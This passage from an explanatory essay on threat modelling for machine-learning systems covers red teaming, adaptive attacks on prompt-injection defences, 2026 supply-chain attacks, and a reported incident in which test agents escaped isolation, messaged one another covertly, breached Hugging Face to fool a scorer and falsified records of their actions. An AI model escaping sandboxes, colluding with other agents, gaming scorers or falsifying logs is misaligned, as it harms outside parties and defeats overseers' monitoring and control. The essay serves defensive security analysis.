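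That last objection applies fairly strongly to the shop. A developer who has never heard of prompt injection can consider "tampering" for every box in the diagram and still not think of the delivery note. The OWASP list might help this developer more than STRIDE, because it includes prompt injection. But Kaur and colleagues also point out that participants thought of structured methods as more work than they need to be. One of STRIDE's pioneers has recommended using its six words as a quick brainstorming aid.

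As a compromise, one large project's security team carried out a structured analysis with outside auditors and turned the results into a checklist that all the developers used when reviewing code. With a similar checklist, the shop's developers could check whether a change lets the assistant read new text from outsiders, reach new data or take a new kind of action. A developer can do this in a minute without knowing how the attack works.

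### Whether the procedure helps

Kaur and colleagues expected structured methods to produce better security, but wrote that nobody had systematically studied whether they do. They made a rough comparison, using an automated tool to count vulnerabilities in 32 of their participants' projects. The three projects with more structured processes had 0, 2 and 95 vulnerabilities. Most of the projects with ad hoc processes had none or one, though some had more than 30.

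The comparison can't show that either approach is better. Three projects are too few, and they differed from the others in size and purpose. A widely used project may also have more known flaws because more people have looked for them.

In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, participants used one of three assigned threat-modelling methods to look for threats in an emulated system. Such an experiment can show which method produces the better list of threats, but a better list doesn't guarantee a safer product. The same limit applies to the harms that Farsight's users listed. A convincing study would assign similar teams to use either a structured method or their usual practice, then have outsiders attack what the teams built.

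The evidence is even less direct for machine learning, because none of the project categories in Kaur's sample is an ML system. The participants built operating systems, password managers, cryptocurrency software and the like. Mink's ML practitioners described some of the same obstacles, particularly a lack of time and security expertise, so they may work ad hoc for similar reasons. Structured threat modelling has not been proven to make an ML team's product safer. The argument for it is that people miss fewer threats when they look at every part of a system in turn.

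### Handing the attack to specialists

A company can also make up for a lack of expertise by hiring people who have it. Red teamers can attack a product without having practice at building it, and they give the developers a list of weaknesses, so the developers don't need to imagine every attack themselves.

In Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), one such team describes its own work. The team advises starting from what a system can do and where people will use it, and found that simple methods often succeed where sophisticated mathematics might seem necessary. It also found ordinary security flaws, including one in an outdated component of a video-processing application. The report is useful evidence of what specialists find, but it can't show how many of those weaknesses the developers would have found themselves in the same amount of time.

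A large group of motivated attackers can find flaws in a defence that its builders missed. Willison describes a 2025 study of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (prompting a model to break its safety rules). Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers held an online competition with a $20,000 prize fund, and its 500 participants defeated all 12 defences.

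Red teaming usually needs a system to attack, so it tends to come late. If a red team discovers the delivery note attack after the shop has launched its assistant, the developers may block only the wording that worked, because limiting the search would mean rebuilding the product. They may also learn less about attackers than if they had drawn the diagram themselves. If a red team finds nothing, other people with different access or more time might still find an attack.

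Readers of a company's safety claims often can't tell how much testing took place. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) compared published examples and found that the term "red teaming" covered practices that differed widely in their purpose, what the testers attacked, who the testers were, what resources they had, and what the company did with the results. The paper warned that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre, a display of safety that provides little of it.

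The shop could use the term "red teaming" for two quite different exercises. In one, ten employees would spend an afternoon trying to make the assistant swear. In the other, specialists would get a copy of the system and a month to try to steal a fictional customer's address. Only the second would test whether the assistant keeps customers' details private.

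## Do researchers and practitioners assume realistic attackers?

Both groups often misjudge attackers. Researchers who design attacks tend to give the attacker more access than deployed systems allow, while those who test defences have often assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence. Practitioners' low concern about attacks is reasonable for some systems, such as a forecasting model that only employees can use, but hard to justify for an agent that reads strangers' messages.

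### The access that attacks need

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compared the access that academic attacks assume with the access that real systems give. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked on AI in industry answered questions about one of their projects, including whether outsiders could reach the training data, submit inputs, see the outputs or obtain the model. Because these questions were about the system rather than how worried participants were, people who knew nothing about attacks could still answer them.

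The researchers matched the answers to six well-studied attacks. The table splits evasion into two versions, because an attacker with a copy of the model needs different access from one without it.

| Attack | What an outsider must be able to do | Participants whose system allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor planted in the training data | Reach the training data and submit inputs | 4.7% |
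| Evasion with a copy of the model | Obtain the model and submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without a copy | Submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Submit inputs and see the outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Submit inputs and see the outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference (working out a sensitive property of the training data) | Obtain the model's weights | 4.8% |

Model extraction and membership inference need the same access but have slightly different figures, probably because 70 participants skipped some questions. Every attack was possible against some systems, so each of the academic threat models had some basis in practice. But a quarter of participants said outsiders had no access to the data, inputs, outputs or model.

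Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can do more than is realistic. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 let the attacker alter between 10 and 30 percent of the training data, and the other three allowed more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 used the same range. In the survey, 30.3 percent of participants took no training data from public sources, and another 20.4 percent took less than a tenth of their data from them. An attacker who could tamper only with public sources could not have carried out most of the published attacks on these participants' systems.

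Even these figures overstate how much data an attacker could alter. If a fifth of a model's training data comes from public web pages, and an attacker controls one in a hundred of them, the attacker can alter only 0.2 percent of the training data.

The researchers found a similar gap in the number of queries. Eight of 11 papers on evasion without a copy of the model needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 percent of participants reported a limit in that range. More common answers were no queries (36.5 percent), fewer than 100 (15.5 percent) and unlimited queries (15.6 percent).

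This comparison makes the gap look wider than it is, because a system without a query limit also permits an attack that needs 1,000 queries. In total, 24.1 percent of participants allowed more than 1,000 queries, which is just over half of those whose systems accepted any queries from outsiders. The typical attack in these papers is therefore realistic for only about a quarter of the systems surveyed.

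The survey may also understate the danger from clients, because it grouped them with employees as people inside the company. Its figures for outsiders would not include clients like those of P08's bank in Mink's interviews, who could query the bank's models. About 17 percent of participants who said outsiders could not reach their training data had nevertheless taken more than half of it from public sources. Almost half of all participants fine-tuned (trained further) models from third parties, which could already contain a backdoor.

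Participants' knowledge of AI security had no significant relationship with the access their systems gave. Grosse and colleagues suggest that the business model or application may determine access instead. A team can therefore have a well-protected model without having thought about attackers.

### Cheaper ways past a model

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by academics and security practitioners, argues that attackers may ignore a weakness they could exploit if something easier works. Many academic evasion attacks depend on calculating a gradient, which shows what small changes to an input would most affect a model's answer.

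In one case, Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial system that detects phishing pages from their appearance, for example by recognising a company's logo. In July 2022 the system couldn't classify 9,174 pages with confidence and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that someone might have designed to fool the model. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. On others they had left out the name or logo. Anyone with an image editor could have done this, although the researchers admit they can't prove how the attackers made the pages.

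The case is good evidence that criminals try to evade machine-learning models by simple means. It is weaker evidence that they use nothing else, because the researchers saw only pages the detector was uncertain about. A page that fooled the detector completely would have got through without being sent to an analyst.

Simple methods are attractive to attackers because they cost less. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why he should prioritise mathematically designed evasion when many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection. He also thought that the expensive part for criminals was building a tool that produced varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace, rather than the mathematics.

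But experts can evade detectors if they have enough access. In a 2021 competition that the paper analyses, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. Three of them needed between 320 and 608 queries, and one of those three was a single person who finished in 12 days. The detectors returned a probability for each page, which real systems often hide.

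Other studies disagree about how well such attacks work on real products. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks that don't need a copy of the model on commercial cloud services, and found them less effective than research papers had reported. By contrast, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied how an attacker could weaken or bypass Gmail's malware detection by attacking only the model it uses to identify file types. The study shows what an attacker might do, but it isn't evidence that criminals have done it.

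*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Defences tested against attackers who don't adapt

Researchers have also made the opposite mistake and underestimated how persistently an attacker would try to break a particular defence. Four reviews re-tested published defences using adaptive attacks.

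| Year | Defences re-tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Ten methods of detecting manipulated inputs | All ten failed |
| 2018 | Nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference | Seven failed |
| 2020 | Thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences | All 13 gave less protection than claimed |
| 2025 | Twelve defences against jailbreaking or prompt injection | All 12 failed, most against over 90% of attacks |

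*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the first of these checks, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports the second. After these checks, researchers began to test their defences more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of new defences whose inventors had tested them against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

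Better tests did not lead to reliable defences. Nearly all of the 13 defences in the 2020 review had passed adaptive tests, but their inventors had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Most of the 13 were no more robust than an undefended model. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the inventors, and every group that replied accepted that the attacks worked. One group did not reply. A developer who reads that a defence "withstood adaptive attacks" therefore still needs to know who designed the attacks and how hard those people tried to break the defence.

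Researchers working on language models then repeated the older mistake. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the study of 12 defences that Willison described, found that they mostly tested against fixed collections of known attacks. Attacks from such a collection had succeeded against one defence 2 percent of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded 96 percent of the time. The study also tested four filters that try to recognise malicious text, and even the most resistant let through 71 percent of attacks. Another defence relied partly on attackers not knowing how it worked. Attacks on it succeeded 76 percent of the time without that knowledge and 95 percent of the time with it.

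An automated attack succeeded in 69 percent of a selected set of test cases, while participants in the online competition collectively succeeded in all of them. A company that runs only an automated test may therefore miss weaknesses that a patient person would find.

None of these reviews took a random sample of defences. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in some tests let them see a filter's confidence scores. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. This is normal in security research, because a defence that resists a strong attacker should resist weaker ones. But a defence that fails the test may still be useful, and the researchers recommend filters as a limited way to block unsophisticated attacks.

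The criticisms that attackers in research have too much access and that they adapt too little can both be right. The phishers in Apruzzese's case probably had no copy of the detector, but they knew that something was reading logos, so they changed them. A realistic threat model for a public product would often assume attackers who have little access and use no advanced mathematics but keep trying until something works. Neither a fixed list of old attacks nor a researcher with a copy of the model imitates such attackers well.

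### What attackers did in 2026

The 2026 record contains far more attacks on AI products than earlier searches found. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* covers AI agents, which have become common since then. According to Help Net Security, the previous year's edition mostly described plausible threats, whereas the 2026 edition lists published flaws, suppliers' warnings or reported breaches for nearly every category of risk.

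Many of these entries are security advisories rather than attacks. An advisory announces a flaw, which a researcher may have found before any criminal did. OWASP counted 57 advisories for n8n, a platform for automating workflows, and 22 for the coding agent Claude Code.

The most prominent real attack in the report was on the LiteLLM package, which many agent frameworks use. In March 2026, attackers obtained the token needed to publish new versions and uploaded two that contained a backdoor. The malicious code was available for three hours, during which there were nearly 47,000 downloads, though this is not a count of victims.

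The attackers stole a credential and used it to tamper with a package. They did not have to manipulate a model, and the same attack could have hit any popular software. The participant in Bieringer's interviews who read about backdoors and thought of tampered Python modules had described this kind of attack fairly well.

It is unclear who was responsible for the LiteLLM attack. Help Net Security's account of the OWASP report attributes it to an autonomous program called hackerbot-claw, which supposedly needed no human direction once launched. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, also from Help Net Security, summarises a report by the security company Mandiant that links supply-chain attacks in the same month to a group called TeamPCP. This second article doesn't mention LiteLLM, so the two accounts may concern different incidents.

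The following table groups the cases in the two articles by whether anyone had to manipulate a model. It leaves out incidents caused by AI laboratories' own agents.

| Case | What happened | Did it require manipulating a model? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Attackers published a tampered package | No |
| postmark-mcp, a connector between agents and outside tools | The publisher released 15 clean versions, then added code that stole data | No |
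| Add-ons for the OpenClaw assistant | Attackers disguised malicious software as automation tools | No |
| TeamPCP's attacks on AI tools | The group stole credentials and data, partly through prompt injection | Partly |
| An accounting agent | It got stuck in a loop and ran up about $50,000 in charges within an hour | No, there was no attacker |

Most of these attacks used ordinary methods on AI products, much as Apruzzese and colleagues would have predicted. But TeamPCP used prompt injection against coding assistants and security scanners built on language models. Prompt injection manipulates a model, though it can take as little effort as blurring a logo. If criminals prefer simple methods, that is a reason to worry less about gradient-based attacks and more about prompt injection.

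Mandiant also found in its own tests that prompt injection remained a main way into companies' AI systems. In one, the testers got an internal assistant to copy confidential code to an account they controlled. The assistant had permission to use the website that hosted the account, so an ordinary rule about approved websites did not stop it.

### Attacks that never reach the record

The small number of recorded attacks on models doesn't show that few occurred, because an attack enters the record only if someone notices it, recognises what it was and reports it publicly.

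Suppose companies notice half of the evasion attacks against them, correctly identify a quarter of those and publish a fifth of the ones they identify. The record would then contain

0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.025,

or one attack in 40. If companies noticed, identified and published half of all attacks on software packages, the record would show 20 times as many package attacks even if both kinds were equally common.

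These shares are invented, but there are good reasons to expect such a difference. Everyone who downloaded the tampered LiteLLM package could compare it with a clean copy, whereas a loan application that fools a bank's model looks like a bad loan. None of Mink's participants reported monitoring for attacks on their models. Searching a database for "adversarial machine learning" would probably also miss attacks recorded as fraud, like those P10 described in Bieringer's study.

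Surveys can uncover unpublished incidents, but only those that respondents noticed. The 2022 survey of 139 practitioners found only two fairly clear attacks on models. Other attacks may have gone unnoticed, but Grosse and colleagues also suggest that attacks are rare because few systems give outsiders the access that many attacks need. Both explanations are plausible, and the available data can't show how much each contributes.

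New laws may improve reporting. The OWASP report lists deadlines ranging from four hours for major incidents under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act to 15 days under a Californian law. From January 2027, New York's law will require reports within 72 hours on incidents involving the most advanced models. But companies can only report attacks they have noticed, and their reports to regulators may not become public.

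The record can also exaggerate some dangers. Security companies gain customers by publicising attacks, and a new kind of attack attracts more attention than another password theft. This bias probably exaggerates the danger of prompt injection more than that of poisoning, because a researcher can demonstrate prompt injection on a well-known product.

### When low concern is reasonable

Whether low concern is a mistake depends on who can reach the system and what they could gain:

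- If only employees can query a model, and its training data comes from the company's own records, the team can reasonably worry more about tampered packages and dishonest staff than about evasion.
- If a public system blocks spam, fraud or phishing, people already have a financial reason to evade it. Its developers should expect attacks, though simple and repeated ones are the most likely.
- If an agent reads text from strangers and can reach private data, low concern is a mistake, because an attacker needs neither special access nor much expertise.

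Practitioners can also be right to reject a defence even if they take the threat seriously. The earlier calculation for a bank assumed that the share of the risk a defence removes is known. Suppose attacks on an agent cost a company $1 million a year, and a defence stops 98 percent of the attacks in a standard test but only 4 percent of adaptive ones. Based on the standard test, the defence would save $980,000 a year, but if all attackers adapted, it would save only $40,000. If adaptive attackers caused half of the losses, it would save $510,000. The company might do better to restrict what the agent can reach, which reduces the loss from a successful attack however clever the attacker is.

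*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that adversarial training, an older defence, still holds up in tests but works poorly for large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and doesn't carry over from one threat model to another. The loss of accuracy supports the concern of the practitioner in Mink's study who said that a bank would not accept a less accurate model.

Attacks may also become easier. According to Mandiant's report, Google's threat researchers disclosed in May 2026 what they called the first publicly confirmed case of a criminal using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. The flaw was in ordinary software, but if AI also makes mathematical attacks on models easier, criminals may have less reason to avoid them.

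Practitioners who feel safe for the wrong reason may not notice when their situation changes. Suppose two developers consider evasion unlikely for a model that only staff can query. One thinks so because outsiders can't submit inputs, and the other because the servers have strong passwords. When the company opens the model to customers, the first developer has a reason to reconsider, but the second doesn't, because the passwords are as strong as before.

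## Should developers treat the model itself as a possible adversary?

Developers who give an AI agent tools should plan for the agent to attack the systems around it, even if they see no sign of hostile aims. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to. Researchers had argued for years about whether AI calls for this kind of caution, mostly by comparing AI with computer security.

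### Ordinary paranoia and deep security

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone, made the case for caution in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He divides the security mindset that Schneier described into two skills. The first, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The second and harder skill, which he tentatively calls "deep security", is finding the assumptions a system's safety depends on and removing as many as possible.

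His main example is a file of users' passwords. A programmer with ordinary paranoia worries that an attacker might read the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the computer. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a login, and an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. Hiding seven keys in seven places would hardly help, because someone who can read one hidden file can probably read the others. The deeper solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that the computer can calculate from the password but can't practically reverse. The system then depends much less on keeping the file secret.

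Yudkowsky suggests writing down such assumptions as plain facts. "Nobody can guess the password" is only a hope. He replaces it with four statements that someone can check: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (it is as hard to guess as one of 2⁵⁰ equally likely passwords), the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. If the one-second limit applies to each connection, the attacker can make at most

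30 × 86,400 × 300,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10¹¹

guesses in 30 days. There are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ possible passwords, so the chance of guessing a particular one is below 1 in 1,400. If the developer later learns that an attacker could open 30 million connections, the same calculation gives a chance of about 7 percent, and the system needs another limit.

Yudkowsky doesn't reject additional defences, and he only guesses that this exercise would teach the deeper skill. He also admits that two true assumptions are better than one false one.

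### From passwords to AI

The dialogue applies these ideas to AI only briefly. Its argument seems to be:

1. A process that selects strongly for some result will find rare states of a system that ordinary use would almost never reach.
2. Training and running advanced AI involve such processes.
3. Developers can't list all the harmful states in advance.
4. Blocking the failures they have imagined will therefore leave others, so safety should depend on as few assumptions as possible about what the AI can discover or do.

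Yudkowsky illustrates the first premise with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a program receiving a billion random inputs a second would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds to receive one of these, but a person who understands the program may find one quickly. In Yudkowsky's view, the danger comes from selection rather than from the attacker's hostility, so he extends the argument to a training process, which selects for high scores but has no intentions.

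Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system that improves itself overnight. He would have the system measure its own progress and stop at a set limit until a programmer approves, rather than have its developers assume that it can't improve much before morning. He would also let it use only approved abilities, so that safety doesn't depend on an operator noticing a dangerous new one in time.

The conclusion depends mostly on the second premise, which the dialogue hardly argues for. People certainly try to steal passwords, but an analogy can't establish whether an AI system will look for ways around its developers' controls. That depends on how they train it and what it learns. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) similarly complain that a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares relies on vague theory illustrated with parables and analogies.

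Deep security may also cost more than it is worth. In a comment on Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a reader with experience of fraud prevention pointed out that large companies accept some fraud every year because stopping it would cost more than the losses. This is sensible when losses are small and recoverable. Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing for systems where a single failure could be disastrous, or where one attacker's discovery helps all other attackers.

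### Does the training process fight back?

Quintin Pope thinks the evidence suggests that alignment (giving AI systems the values their developers intend) will be fairly easy. In 2023 he objected that machine learning is unlike computer security. A filter that stops 99 percent of new attacks may soon stop almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But if a training method produces acceptable values 99 percent of the time, the training process won't change to defeat it. Pope accepted that users attack models with carefully chosen prompts, and that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. He argued that developers should avoid creating such an AI in the first place, and that doing so doesn't pit them against an intelligent opponent.

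Pope also argued that machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a security system. Developers can often swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, or double its size without redesigning the training. Swapping two steps in an encryption procedure would usually make it useless or insecure. This is a good reason to distrust intuitions borrowed from cryptography, but it shows only that models withstand changes nobody chose for their harmful effect, just as the spam filter in the first section worked on almost all ordinary messages.

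One reply to Pope is that training, though not hostile, is a search for whatever scores well, which may not be what the developers wanted. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, and 99 solve programming problems honestly while one has learned to tamper with the tests. If tampering earns the highest score, a developer who keeps the highest scorer will keep the dishonest version, even though a version picked at random would have a 99 percent chance of being honest. Pope's 99 percent is therefore reassuring only if the developer's way of choosing models doesn't favour the bad ones.

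*Security Mindset* (elspood, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who had worked in computer security since 2000, makes a more practical case for the comparison. It appeared before Pope's objection, so it doesn't respond to him. One of elspood's clients had the same flaw in its website every year because it blocked only the attack described in each report and never fixed how the site handled text. Elspood still recommends listing known attacks, since enough examples may reveal a general solution. Development teams had to write at least three "abuser stories" for each planned feature, describing how someone could misuse it.

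The post also shows how hard general solutions are to find. After years of work, elspood had scalable solutions for only about 80 percent of the types of flaw in web applications. These often denied programmers access to risky functions, an approach elspood doubted would suit most AI research. In the comments, elspood called alignment a different kind of problem in many ways, and could imagine people solving it before software security.

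The client's experience is good evidence that patching fails against a person who keeps looking for flaws, but not that a trained model will look for them. When Pope wrote, he could reasonably say that the pressure on chatbots came from their users, not the models, but the events of 2026 make that harder to say about agents.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve hidden data. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some are impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents broke out of their isolated environments and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

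OpenAI let outside investigators examine the agents' behaviour. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

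OpenAI's account implies that its tests depended on at least four assumptions:

| Assumption | What happened | What OpenAI has changed or is changing |
|---|---|---|
| The isolated environments would keep agents off the internet | Agents got out through an internal service for installing software, which had limited internet access | Stronger isolation, so that one compromised component should not be enough to reach the internet |
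| Agents on separate tasks would work separately | They used the same service to exchange messages | More isolated environments, and training that teaches models to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Internal tests could run with fewer safeguards than public products | Nobody was monitoring the agents' written reasoning during these tests | Compulsory monitoring whenever models this capable use tools in tests or reinforcement learning (training by reward) |
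| Staff would recognise and pass on serious warnings | One team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response in July did not know how significant this was | Automatic alerts, and clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a test |

OpenAI had some basis for the first assumption, because it had tested the isolation beforehand, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. The installation service was useful to the agents because they all shared it. Wijk and colleagues understood that its makers had not designed it to keep users from communicating. A threat model that covered only each agent's path to the internet would have missed the paths between agents.

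OpenAI first responded much as elspood's client had. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents brought the service down. The security team blocked a known way of gaining extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. The team had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but the tests still depended on the service having no others. By 8 July, the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. OpenAI noticed this later activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

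### Patches and deeper changes

Some of OpenAI's changes go further than patching, because they keep the isolation intact even if any one component fails. A reader of Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) proposed a simpler approach, running such tests on machines with no connection to the internet or other machines. The agents needed to install software, but the testers could copy a fixed set of packages onto each machine beforehand. This would limit what the tests could measure and make them less convenient to run, but it would also protect outsiders from undiscovered flaws.

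Other changes still depend on people reacting quickly. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice, because the agents have to stop unless someone shows that their behaviour is harmless. But it is safe only if the agents can't do serious damage in half an hour, and he warned against depending on an AI being slower than its operators. OpenAI says it eventually wants to shut down the activity automatically in severe cases.

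Monitoring assumes that the reasoning an agent writes down reveals what it is doing. It often did in July. After studying the incident, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it was running in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents tried to falsify records of their actions but showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the automated scorer to read it. Future models might write less openly if they learn that someone reads their reasoning and acts on it.

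OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. This supports Pope's view that current training can make models behave well in ordinary use, but isolation is still necessary. Suppose 5 percent of 20,000 agents, or 1,000, would attack the systems around them without that setup. A hundredfold reduction leaves ten, and if they can communicate, one success may be enough for all of them.

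### What the agents were trying to do

Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to find the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents could already produce the answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

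Training may have encouraged this. OpenAI reports that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the run then reinforced it. Pope advised preventing bad behaviour by not rewarding it, and OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. The training process didn't have to be adversarial to produce agents that worked against their developers, so Pope can be right about training while Yudkowsky is right about how to contain those agents.

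A commenter on Cotra's post thought the simplest explanation was that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information were useful for this. This fits much of the evidence, but some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began because the models had learned to cooperate in training and kept doing so in tests where they were supposed to work alone. The same habit might explain why some agents took that risk. Neither explanation requires a wish to harm people or gain power.

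Cotra considers the incident much more serious. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, not hundreds working together. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This personal judgement depends partly on her expectation that AI will keep improving very quickly. The attempts to falsify records support her concern, because people might later rely on the same records. But only about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified actions. The ones investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated purpose was always to deceive the scorer, not a person.

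The agents also behaved differently from one another. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and some refused to take part. One hesitated, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Pope had argued that a model doesn't need to resist every harmful influence if it tends to avoid them, but over 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack quickly joined in.

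The investigators could not determine what the agents would do in other circumstances. METR and Redwood Research had agreed with OpenAI on a scope that excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse. The investigators spent six days at the company, but METR has said that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read around 1,300 very long transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

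The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, given many of them tasks that no model had solved, and switched off protections that it uses in its products. An email assistant in ordinary use may never behave like this. However, Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, so the behaviour is not limited to one research model.

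A developer deciding what an agent can reach doesn't need to know its aims. In a threat model, the agent is an attacker who may want only a high score, who knows whatever it can read, and who can reach every service connected to its environment. Hugging Face suffered the same breach whether the agents were hostile or merely persistent. Aims matter more when a company decides whether to release a model. If the agents cheated only because their tasks were impossible, better tasks and a reward for stopping may solve much of the problem. But a model that had learned to deceive its developers might behave well on the new tasks and still misbehave later.

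## Can adversarial thinking be taught and measured?

Students can often reason about an attacker once somebody tells them one exists, but few seem to think of one unprompted. Classroom exercises can draw their attention to new kinds of risk. However, no study has shown that the effect lasts, or that it leads students to build safer machine-learning systems. Researchers have mostly measured confidence and interest, which are poor guides to skill.

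### What students notice with and without a warning

Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025), in *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, watched 15 American undergraduates try to secure an adventure game. Each student worked alone for an hour over Zoom while thinking aloud. When a player paused the game, it produced a passcode for resuming later. In the students' version, the passcode was the name of the level, and they had to design something safer. Only two of the students had taken a security-related course, in both cases cryptography.

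Thirteen of the 15 students recognised at least one threat, and the other two never considered an attacker. Eight attacked the game themselves. P4 typed in the name of a late level and skipped straight to it. P7 noticed almost immediately that a player on the third level could have collected at most four health upgrades, so a third-level passcode with six had to be forged.

Many of the defences were weak. Three students used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed distance along the alphabet, so anyone who works out one letter can read the rest. Jensen and colleagues deliberately recorded whether students thought about security rather than whether their defences worked.

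They had also told the students that players would try to cheat and that other participants might try to break their code. Tahaei, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) gave no such warning in the study they report in *I Don't Know Too Much About It*. In July 2018 they interviewed 20 computer-science students at a British university, recruiting them without mentioning security or privacy, and asked them to list features for an app for class discussions. Only four mentioned security or privacy. Ten of the 20 had taken a security course, and seven of those ten mentioned neither.

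The two results fit the surveys of practitioners, in which far more people explained why poisoning was relevant after reading a description of it than had mentioned it unprompted. But the tasks also differed in other ways. A game with a cheating player leads people to think about attacks, while someone listing an app's features may leave out security because it seems too obvious to mention. One of Tahaei's participants, PS04, considered security part of every requirement.

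Many of Tahaei's participants were comfortable trusting strangers' code. PS08 lacked the time and skill to check millions of lines, so he relied on signs of popularity, such as 2,000 GitHub stars, and assumed someone would have reported any problem. He admitted this might be foolish. PS12 imported neural-network libraries to avoid learning the mathematics of each algorithm. These are sensible ways to save time, but the same reliance on popularity made the fake Privacy Filter on Hugging Face convincing.

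Tahaei and colleagues found that the students' attitudes already resembled those of professional developers, and suggest that such attitudes may form early. But several participants had worked in industry, so they may have picked up some of these attitudes there.

### Security in computing degrees

There seems to be no count of how many machine-learning degrees require a security course. The closest evidence is about computer science in general. According to Jensen and colleagues, curriculum guidelines have included security since 2013, but many students still graduate without meaningful exposure to it. Universities offer few security courses, make them optional, or require several other courses first.

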